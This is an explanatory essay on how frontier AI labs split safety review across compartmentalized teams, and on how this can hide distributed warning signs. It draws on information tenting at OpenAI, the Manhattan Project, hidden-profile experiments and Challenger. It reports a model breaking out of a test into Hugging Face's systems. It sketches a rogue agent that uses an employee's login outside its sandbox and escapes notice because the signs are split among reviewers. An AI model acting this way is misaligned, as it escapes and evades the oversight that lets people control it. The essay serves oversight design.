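# Compartmentalized review and the blind spots it creates in frontier AI oversight

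## How frontier AI labs divide the work of review

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their models write software, look for security flaws and work for hours as agents, taking actions on computers instead of only answering questions. A thief can steal such a model, a criminal can misuse it, or it can act against its developers' instructions. Because these risks are unrelated, labs have several groups of reviewers, and almost none of them look at the whole system. This division is often harmless and partly deliberate. It becomes a problem when the signs of a single danger are spread across several reviewers and each sees too little to be concerned.

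### From training run to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages for a new model (research, use inside the company, and release to the public). The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), covers the process stage by stage.

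During research, the model trains on machines that the company has cut off from the internet. Information security staff, who protect networks, computers and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), are mainly responsible for this stage. OpenAI uses three barriers: a sandbox that restricts what the model may touch, virtual machines that separate its work from the hardware, and a boundary around the whole cluster. Software monitors everything the model produces. If the model reaches the internet, the system pages the security team and stops the job. OpenAI rebuilt these defences after its models broke out of a test in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

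Insider-risk staff watch the people who work at a lab. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors internal systems for unusual activity.

Alignment teams check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Their main methods, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), are fixed test sets, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests the model's good behaviour. Before employees get a new model, testers check whether it bypasses security restrictions. They also replay old sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to act. Dangerous-capability testers assess how much harm the model could do if it or its user tried to cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025)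 has them track biological and chemical capabilities, cyberattack, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

Employees then start using the model for real work and become its first product testers. The model can now reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. Monitors at this stage watch especially for the model leaking confidential data.

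Before publicly releasing its most capable models, OpenAI also brings in external evaluators to test them or review its safety claims. Reviewers go back through the alerts from the period of internal use, and the company publishes its test results in a "system card". Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, also test some models. In its Governance Framework, however, OpenAI mentions governments mainly as sources of feedback on its risk assessments.

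The results go to a Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership. It can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, the committee reviewed the safety assessment, and OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on later models and on monitoring after release.

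The people at the top of a lab have the widest view, but they mostly see what the teams below have written up, so they may never learn of a warning sign that no team thought worth reporting. A partial remedy would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. Other safety-critical industries use safety cases, and writing one would force somebody to bring together evidence from several teams. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and feedback). OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

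OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox is both, so the response depends heavily on whether the person who first sorts the report tells the other team. The AI safety plan does include a procedure for notifying the appropriate teams.

### Why each reviewer sees only a part

The most obvious reason labs restrict access to projects is fear of theft and leaks. A *compartment* is a project or body of information open only to people approved for it, such as the training method of an unannounced model. *Need-to-know* is the rule that a person gets information only if their own task requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. Under that rule, a senior biologist who tests models for weapons risk is not entitled to see the training code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires need-to-know access for the company's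 more dangerous models. It also lets any employee ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive material. This is much more useful to employees who already suspect a problem than to those who don't know there is anything to ask about.

User privacy restricts access to a different set of records, users' conversations with chatbots. These can contain medical details or business plans, and OpenAI lists customer data alongside model weights among the assets it protects from unauthorized access. Its investigators can still combine information from several accounts to catch, for example, a hacker who spreads the work across them. Presumably, an alignment researcher at the same company would need a separate justification to open those records, and an external evaluator would need a stronger one.

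Specialization would divide the work even if nobody had any secrets. A *narrow remit* is an assignment that limits what a reviewer examines, whether or not secrecy is the reason. Suppose a team is testing whether a model helps people make pathogens. If the model also probes the limits of the test environment, that behavior is another team's responsibility, and the record of it may stay in a log that nobody reads.

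How finely OpenAI divides this work is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). CTech's summary of the Financial Times report says existing groups took over the team's work, with separate teams for areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". If the report is right, the change could either improve or reduce visibility. Specialists would work more closely with the people building the models, but fewer people would be responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole.

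Contract terms determine how labs divide review work among outsiders. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations whose staff would assess its safety work from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with employees the company has not pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

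The reasons for dividing review need different solutions. A lab can quickly relax a secrecy rule, but doing so won't give a virologist the expertise of a network engineer.

### Information tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI's compartments are the ones outsiders know most about. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had adopted "information tenting", a policy that lets employees see and discuss a project only after the company has formally admitted them to it, or "read them in". The policy closed off code, data and conversations between teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes even senior staff as walled off from one another, depending on the project.

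The standard example is o1, which OpenAI developed under the codename Strawberry. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only people cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in shared office space. According to McKay, the restrictions began in the summer of 2024 and tightened after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI believed had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI attributed the changes to a general investment in security, not to any particular incident.

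One person told the Financial Times that access "got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," but has since loosened, and that "more people are being read in on the things they need to be" without getting access to the rest. This matters for safety review because, under an all-or-nothing rule, a reviewer who needs one fact about a project must either get access to the whole project, which the security team will resist, or do without. Finer-grained access lets the lab share just that fact, but someone must still work out in advance which fact the reviewer needs.

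All of these articles draw on the same Financial Times report and its unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. The person quoted was familiar with the policy but may not have been on the staff. The complaints are about slow work and awkward collaboration, and nobody in these accounts describes a safety warning that failed to reach the right people because information was compartmentalized.

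### What employees learn, and what other labs disclose

In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Buck and Anders tried to estimate how much an ordinary lab employee knows. They asked how far into the future a well-connected outsider would have to see to be as well informed as someone who joined a frontier lab today. Their median guess was 2.5 months, close to the median answer of the lab staff they had asked.

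Buck and Anders think employees learn most about how companies train models to behave, which alignment problems keep coming up, and how colleagues react to evidence of trouble. Employees learn less than one might expect about competitors, whose confidential information reaches them only as gossip, and about the parts of their own company that "some compartmentalization" hides from them. Buck and Anders still think that being a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between what an outside researcher knows and what the chief executive knows.

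That estimate counts against the idea that staff are uninformed, but it is a guess by outsiders. It also covers information that helps a researcher choose good safety work, which is slightly different from what matters here, such as an odd log entry on another team's server. An employee could know a lot about which safety work is useful without knowing about the log entry. In the essay, Buck and Anders also expect that if one company pulls far ahead, it will become more opaque just when the information matters most.

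Little is public about how labs other than OpenAI restrict internal access. Anthropic commits not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable, and it raises its security as models cross set capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a recruiting guide for security engineers, describes a team that builds the systems governing "who, and what, can access Anthropic's most sensitive assets", but the guide is hosted on an outside site and its authorship is unconfirmed. Neither the commitments nor the guide specifies which employees may see which projects. Google DeepMind and Meta have published risk frameworks, but these deal mainly with danger thresholds and safeguards, and no account of their internal access rules comparable to the tenting story seems to be public. OpenAI may look like the most compartmentalized lab only because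 its insiders talked to a newspaper.

### When the signs lie with different people

The table sets out the reviewers at a typical lab. The signs in the last column are invented.

| Reviewer | What they examine | A sign they might notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information security | Networks, machines, access to weights | A training machine contacts an unknown address |
| Insider-risk staff | Conduct of employees and contractors | An account is busy while its owner is on holiday |
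| Alignment and safety teams | Whether the model behaves as intended | The model's written reasoning mentions a way around a restriction |
| Dangerous-capability testers | Skill at hacking, weapons work, AI research | Hacking scores jump between two versions |
| Product testers | Behaviour in everyday use | A coding agent finishes a task it had no permission for |
| External evaluators and contractors | Whatever their contract covers | The model seems to recognize that it is in a test |
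| Government institutes | Mostly risks to national security | The model finds a flaw in the testing software |
| Internal safety committee | Reports written for a decision | Two teams' reports disagree |
| Board committee | Briefings and past decisions | Management keeps postponing the same fix |

Together, the top four rows suggest that an agent has obtained an employee's login and is working outside its sandbox, but each row alone has an ordinary explanation: a bad network setting, a script someone forgot to switch off, a stray remark, better training. This is a *distributed anomaly*, a problem whose signs are spread across several reviewers, none of whom sees enough of them to raise an alarm.

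An *integrator* is a person or group with access across compartments whose job is to connect the signs and raise the alarm. Here, the integrator would be able to read all four sets of records and be responsible for checking whether they are related. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group comes fairly close on paper, but it normally judges reports on a model rather than comparing the previous night's logs. *Escalation* means passing a sign to someone with authority to stop or change the activity. A security engineer who calls the head of research and asks for a halt to the run has escalated, while one who only mentions the strange address in a team chat has shared the sign without escalating it.

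Suppose the lab misses the rogue agent. This could have happened in four different ways, which accounts of failures often fail to distinguish. First, the security engineer may have seen the connection but been forbidden to discuss it with the alignment team because the project was in a tent. Second, everyone may have been free to talk, but nobody had the job of putting the signs together. Third, the reviewers may have met and looked at all four signs, but wrongly blamed the bad network setting. Fourth, nobody may have been monitoring the machine, so there was no record of the connection. Wider access directly fixes only the first problem. It might help with the second if a curious person happens to look, but it does nothing about a log that doesn't exist.

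There are three competing positions on what labs should do. Defenders of narrow access argue that each additional person who can see a sensitive project makes a leak more likely, so reviewers should see only what their own task requires. Defenders of wide visibility argue that nobody can know beforehand which details will matter in combination, so many reviewers should be able to see models, infrastructure, tests, incidents and decisions together. A third group would keep the compartments for most people but give a small group of integrators access to all of them and a duty to raise the alarm.

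## The case for narrow access

The best-known example of narrow access is the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, let each person know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". He called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

The Manhattan Project's regulations allowed employees only the information their work required. They worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. The Army handed out plant blueprints in pieces and told plant managers to split orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that outsiders could not easily guess what the materials were for. The restrictions applied regardless of rank, and most members of Congress knew nothing about the bomb, even though Congress was funding it.

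Groves wanted to keep the project secret from the Axis powers, but he also thought the rule made people work faster by making them "stick to their knitting" instead of following their curiosity into other people's problems. He worried, too, that an enemy could assemble a secret from scraps that were harmless on their own. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he explains that intelligence agencies get much of their knowledge this way. A spy who does this is doing an integrator's job for the other side. This is probably the best argument for narrow access in an AI lab, because anyone who can see enough to connect the warning signs can often piece together the lab's secrets too.

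Many of the project's scientists disagreed that compartments were efficient. Leo Szilard, a physicist, told Congress after the war that without them, scientists would have realized eighteen months earlier that the project could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. Nobody put two and two together, he said, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". The eighteen months is his own estimate, and he was one of the policy's loudest critics. James Franck, another physicist on the project, conceded in 1945 that the Army had to be strict about secrecy, but said it had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

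In practice Groves softened the rule. A June 1943 agreement let named scientists in Chicago and at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, exchange specified kinds of information. He also told everyone on the project to bypass their superiors and telephone him if they thought something would delay the bomb by even a day. So a project can restrict access to information and still let anyone report a problem to the top. But people can only report what they recognize as a problem, and most of the project's workers did not know exactly what their own plant was making.

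### Spies inside the compartments

One objection to Groves is that the Soviet Union got the secrets anyway. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, and Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist there, both passed on details of the bomb's design. Neither knew about the other, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Army counterintelligence learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war. Need-to-know rules could not have stopped either man from betraying his own work, because he needed that information to do his job.

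Defenders of the rule can answer that Los Alamos did not really follow it. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists talk freely within the laboratory, and he let them read any document that would help their work. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that people at the colloquium discussed too much of the overall project, and he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. The Nuclear Museum describes this openness as an exception for the top scientists, while everyone else kept to their own tasks.

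This answer is only partly convincing. Soviet agents also got technical information out of the laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago, which had no such exception. The material from Los Alamos was the most useful to them, but Los Alamos also had the most useful secrets, so it's hard to tell how much the openness contributed. Narrow access can limit how many people are able to betray a secret and how much each of them can give away. Catching a traitor who has authorized access is a separate job, which at a lab falls to the insider-risk staff.

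### What labs have to lose

For AI labs, the argument for narrow access starts with model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, makes this argument and calls the weights a lab's crown jewels. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, writes in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that his research group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, a Meta model with public weights, for a few hundred dollars.

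RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five classes and described a security level to match each. The weakest attacker is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest is a state operation with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND's list of steps labs could take right away includes cutting the number of people authorized to access the weights and setting up insider-threat programs.

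Limiting access to a model's weights hinders safety review very little, because hardly any reviewer needs a copy. A lab can keep the weights on a few guarded servers and let outside testers question the model through an API, an interface for using it remotely. OpenAI described its arrangement with outsiders this way in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Researchers who study a model's internal computations need more access than an API provides, but they can work on the lab's own machines.

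Training methods are a harder case. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Stealing weights gets a thief one model, but a thief who takes a training method can improve every model they train afterwards, provided they have the chips and engineers to use it. Some of the most valuable methods fit into a few sentences, and they exist in code, chat messages and people's heads as well as on servers. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that one could leak through casual conversation at a party.

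Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts and identified 44 routes of attack. The experts were most worried about human spying and careless talk, which technical controls alone can't prevent. The proposed defense is a modern form of Groves's rule, under which fewer machines and documents should hold an insight and fewer people should know all of it. At the top two of five security levels, a lab would need isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on its researchers' travel and communication.

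This supports narrow access less strongly than it might seem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a lab would need to do to protect its insights, but leave the lab to decide which ones deserve protection. They focus on theft and leakage, and the main drawbacks they emphasize are slower research and less collaboration. How many safety warnings a lab would miss under such restrictions is a separate question.

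Insiders are a real threat to AI labs. In 2024 a federal grand jury indicted a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Labs' defenses are probably still too weak to stop the strongest attackers, judging by two estimates from outside the labs. Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most labs were between RAND's second and third security levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at about the third, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders acting alone but not a well-resourced state.

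### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Officials say he was trying to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the complaint against an OpenAI engineer. OpenAI staff found the device around September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a meeting room, about two days after someone had put it there. The engineer had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there. On October 5, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his ID next to a similar recorder. These are allegations, and the defense has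 asked the public to withhold judgment.

Reuters added details in a November story, which AsiaOne ran as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). According to a court filing, the engineer used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. But the charge is intercepting conversations, not spying for a government.

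If the allegations are true, OpenAI's access rules did some good. The engineer could not attend the meetings, so he had to plant a device, which is riskier than taking notes. But the AI tool is a worry for anyone relying on compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal assistants with broad access may show people information from compartments they don't belong to. The press accounts don't indicate that the documents the engineer found were off limits to him. Still, a tool that can search everything lets every user do the same, unless the company ties it to each user's permissions.

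Reuters also spoke to five people who said that OpenAI employees had warned about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. One complaint was that most of the company's code sat in a single shared store, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The store's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate, restricted stores and that the shared one does not contain model weights. One of the sources said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

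This account seems at odds with OpenAI's reputation for information tenting, but the company may have restricted who could talk about a project while letting any engineer read much of the code. Employees took their warnings to senior leaders and the board, and some thought management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. If they were right, the problem was management's priorities, and neither wider nor narrower access would have solved it.

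### How the risk grows with the number of readers

Suppose *n* people can read a secret, and each independently has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year. The chance that nobody leaks it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 2% with 4 readers and 63% with 200.

| Yearly chance that one reader leaks | 4 readers | 20 readers | 200 readers |
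| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 8% | 33% | 98% |

The 0.5% is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate at a lab. The Manhattan Project allows a very rough check. Its investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, so the rate, spread over two or three years, was around 0.5% per person per year. But most of these cases seem to have been accidental, and the count leaves out leaks that nobody noticed at the time, such as those by Fuchs and Hall.

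The formula holds only if readers leak independently, which is questionable. Fuchs and Hall acted separately, but several of the Berkeley leakers belonged to the same circle of Communists and sympathizers. If leakers come in groups like this, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives, though each leak is likely to be worse. Some thefts, such as a hacker breaking into the server, don't depend on how many people can open the file.

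Some readers are also riskier than others. According to Ladish, Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into the less secure companies on the project and working their way into others from there. An external evaluator with poor security could similarly be a greater danger than dozens of a lab's own staff. Attackers also choose their targets, so if only four people know a secret, a foreign intelligence service can concentrate on those four. If this raises each person's risk from 0.5% to 5%, the chance of a leak rises from about 2% to about 19%, which is still far below 63%.

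Under the same formula, adding a fifth reader to a group of four raises the yearly risk by about 0.5 percentage points, while adding one to a group of 200 raises it by less than 0.2. Once hundreds of engineers know a training method, keeping out one more safety reviewer protects very little, unless that reviewer would also see many other secrets. One person with such wide access can do enormous damage, as the American leakers Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira did. Senior staff can misuse it too, as the FBI's Robert Hanssen did when he spied for Moscow.

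### Reasons that go beyond protecting secrets

A lab would have reasons to restrict access even if no competitor or government wanted its technology. The simplest is user privacy. In 2019 prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees over a scheme to take private information from users' accounts and give it to Saudi officials, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. People tell chatbots things they would never post on Twitter, so the potential harm is greater. This is a good reason to restrict access to conversations and account records, but not to training code, server logs without user data, or the results of a lab's own tests. Even when conversations are restricted, a misuse investigator can often tell other teams, without identifying the user, that a model helped someone attack a network.

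Another argument is that reviewers judge better if they haven't seen each other's conclusions. Suppose two reviewers examine the same safety evidence, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is only 4%, but if the second trusts the first, it is still 20%. The spies Fuchs and Hall, for example, did not know about each other, so the Soviets could use Hall's reports as independent confirmation of what Fuchs had told them.

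But this worked only because someone in the Soviet Union could read both sets of reports. Independence is a reason to keep reviewers' conclusions apart until each has written theirs down and they can be compared, but not to withhold the underlying evidence. It also doesn't help with a distributed anomaly, where each reviewer may be right that their own fragment is harmless. And if both reviewers rely on the same faulty test, their mistakes are no longer independent.

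The last argument is that compartments limit the damage when something goes wrong. A thief, a careless employee or a rogue AI agent that gets into one project does not automatically get into the rest. This matters more as labs use agents internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that a lab may let its internal systems read private code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Applying need-to-know to agents would limit what a misbehaving one can reach without taking anything away from human reviewers.

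However, compartments often fail to contain information. Fuchs had worked on uranium separation in New York before he went to Los Alamos, and he took that knowledge with him. Ladish describes a breach in which Chinese hackers stole 22 million US government personnel records. The CIA kept its own records in a separate database, so the hackers didn't get them. But some CIA officers were posing as diplomats, and the hackers could identify them by looking for State Department staff who were missing from the stolen files.

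Containment is most valuable for things an intruder can use directly, such as weights, passwords and control over training runs, and much less valuable for a note that a model behaved strangely. Some incident reports describe security holes that an attacker could exploit, but that justifies restricting the reports only until someone fixes the holes.

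## The case for letting reviewers see the whole system

Need-to-know rules work only if somebody can tell in advance who needs to know what, and defenders of wide visibility doubt that anyone can. They propose *whole-system visibility*, in which at least one reviewer can see models, infrastructure, tests, incidents and decisions together. They often cite the September 11 attacks, but a hypothetical example with numbers shows more clearly how a warning gets lost.

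### How a warning disappears between five reviewers

Suppose one project in 1,000 is dangerous. Five reviewers examine every project, and each looks for a different sign of danger. Each sign appears in 60% of dangerous projects and 20% of safe ones. Within each group, the signs are independent, so finding one makes the others no more likely.

One reviewer finds their sign in a project. Out of 100,000 projects, 100 are dangerous, and 60 of those show the sign, but so do 19,980 of the 99,900 safe projects. The chance that this project is dangerous is therefore 60 in 20,040, or about 0.3%. That is three times the original risk, but still low enough that a sensible reviewer with other work to do would move on.

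Now suppose all five reviewers find their signs in the same project. Before anyone looks, the odds of danger are 1 to 999. Each sign is three times as common in dangerous projects as in safe ones, so each multiplies the odds by three. Five signs multiply them by 3^5, or 243, which makes the odds 243 to 999, a probability of about 20%. Nobody knows this, because each reviewer has seen only one sign and, on that evidence, correctly puts the risk at 0.3%.

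Reviewers who find nothing also have useful information. A sign is missing from 40% of dangerous projects and 80% of safe ones, so its absence halves the odds that a project is dangerous. If four reviewers each find a sign and a fifth does not, the probability that the project is dangerous is about 4%.

The lab has to decide how many of the five signs should trigger an investigation. If each sign appears with probability *p*, the chance that at least four appear is 5 × *p*^4 × (1 − *p*) + *p*^5. For a dangerous project, *p* is 0.6 and the sum is 0.259 + 0.078, so a rule that requires four signs flags about 34% of dangerous projects. For a safe project, *p* is 0.2 and the sum is 0.0064 + 0.0003, so the same rule flags about 7 safe projects per 1,000. The table compares this rule with others.

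| What triggers an investigation | Dangerous projects caught | Safe projects flagged per 1,000 | Chance that a flagged project is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One particular reviewer's sign | 60% | 200 | 0.3% |
| Any of the five signs | 99% | 672 | 0.15% |
| Three or more signs | 68% | 58 | 1.2% |
| Four or more signs | 34% | 7 | 4.8% |
| All five signs | 8% | 0.3 | 20% |

Requiring four signs nearly eliminates false alarms but misses two-thirds of the dangerous projects, so it isn't plainly better than trusting one reviewer. Requiring three signs produces fewer false alarms than the lone reviewer and misses fewer dangerous projects, but only someone who can see all five results can apply that rule.

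That person would need little more than a five-item checklist, because the example specifies in advance which signs matter. Real labs also face dangers that nobody has listed, and somebody has to read the underlying records to catch those. The argument for wide visibility is most persuasive for these unlisted dangers.

### When the signs share one source

The calculation depends heavily on the signs being independent. Suppose all five reviewers are reacting to the same log entry, so that either all of them see a sign or none does. Five signs are then no stronger evidence than one, and the probability of danger is back to 0.3%. The four-sign rule performs the same as the lone reviewer, catching 60% of dangerous projects and flagging 200 safe ones.

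A much weaker connection also makes the signs far less reliable. Suppose a harmless fault, such as a bad network setting, produces all five signs in 1% of safe projects, and the signs otherwise behave as before. The four-sign rule then flags about 17 safe projects per 1,000 instead of 7, and the probability of danger when all five signs appear falls from 20% to 0.7%.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes how people in discussions repeat arguments that everyone already knows and fail to correct for the repetition. A manager who hears about the same log entry from five teams could easily count it as five warnings.

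Adding up reviewers' verdicts can also hide a danger. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. All three vote guilty, although together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones. A safety committee that reads only each team's conclusion could make the same mistake. It needs to see the evidence behind the conclusions and know where that evidence came from.

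### Groups whose members hold different facts

Labs might hope to avoid these problems by keeping the work divided and having the reviewers meet. Psychologists have tested how well such meetings work with "hidden profiles," problems in which the group together has enough information to find the best answer, but each member's share points to a worse one.

In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A was designed to be the best, with eight good points, four bad and four neutral. The other two each had four good points, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two members read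 the same good points. Each of these groups still had every fact among its members, and the researchers had warned them that their information might be incomplete.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups whose facts were divided among members, only 18% did, which is worse than picking at random. Discussion didn't help, and in the version that tilted members towards candidate B, B's support rose from 61% beforehand to 75% afterwards. The seven divided groups that did choose A all included at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

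Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

The problem extends beyond students with nothing at stake. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons studied senior executives who each looked up their own information about job candidates. They too talked more about shared facts than about facts only one of them had found, though the reasons seemed to differ from those in the laboratory. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best option, but their groups still did worse than guessing.

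Part of the explanation is social. When someone mentions a fact that nobody else knows, the others can't confirm it and respond with less enthusiasm, so the speaker may not bring it up again. People who mention familiar facts come across as more competent, according to the National Communication Association. The only virologist in a room of software engineers might stop raising a point for these reasons.

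But people also resist new facts when there is no group to impress. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information, then had them read the record of a discussion that revealed every fact. The participants still hardly ever found the best answer. Once people have a preference, they seem to judge later evidence in light of it. This suggests that reviewers should see the full evidence before they settle on an explanation, since sharing it in a meeting at the end may be too late.

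These experiments support giving reviewers wide visibility over the simpler plan of dividing the work and then holding a meeting, but the benefit is probably smaller than they suggest. Stasser and Titus divided the facts to mislead people, and about three-quarters of the group members who got only some of the facts initially preferred the wrong candidate. A lab's division of work often won't mislead reviewers in this way. The students who got all the facts also had only 48 short ones to read, while a lab can't expect every reviewer to read all of its logs.

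### Structural secrecy at NASA

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the classic case of an organization losing track of a danger that no secrecy rule had hidden. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings that sealed these joints had shown damage on earlier flights.

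In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed NASA's failure partly to "structural secrecy". She meant that an organization's ordinary division of labor, hierarchy and paperwork can keep people from understanding what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything.

On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, argued that it was too cold to fly. Their managers overruled them during a teleconference with NASA staff. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the dispute. In Vaughan's account, the managers who didn't pass it on were following NASA's reporting rules, because they considered the matter settled at their level.

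Similarly, in earlier launch reviews, engineers knew the O-ring problem in detail, but presenters condensed it at each step up the hierarchy, so the people at the top saw a short summary and lacked the specialist knowledge to reexamine the problem. An AI lab's safety committee, which mostly reads other teams' reports, is in much the same position.

Division of labor was only part of the cause. The people who knew most about the O-rings had also come to accept the damage as a tolerable risk, because flight after flight had returned safely. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. If senior officials had been able to see more, they would have heard the engineers' objections, but they would also have seen years of paperwork that described the joint as acceptable. It's hard to be sure which they would have believed.

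### Why an audit of one part can mislead

The most detailed version of this argument for AI appears in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that independent experts with deep access to confidential information should check labs' safety and security claims. The paper warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company as a whole.

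Reviewers who see only part of a system can miss risks in several ways. An auditor may examine a lab's best-behaved product and never see a riskier internal model. Accurate findings may go out of date within days because the lab gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm inside an automated system that chains many steps. Or a lab may guard its public product well but leave its training machines exposed to thieves.

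The chat-window case comes closest to a distributed anomaly, because each part looks safe and only the combination is dangerous. In the other cases, the auditor has looked in the wrong place or at the wrong time, so wider access would help only if the auditor thought to use it.

Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to combine evidence about the lab's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware records can show a large amount of unexplained computing, which could point to an unannounced training run. Evidence about governance is useful partly because an auditor who knows who wrote a document, and under what pressures, can better judge how far to trust it.

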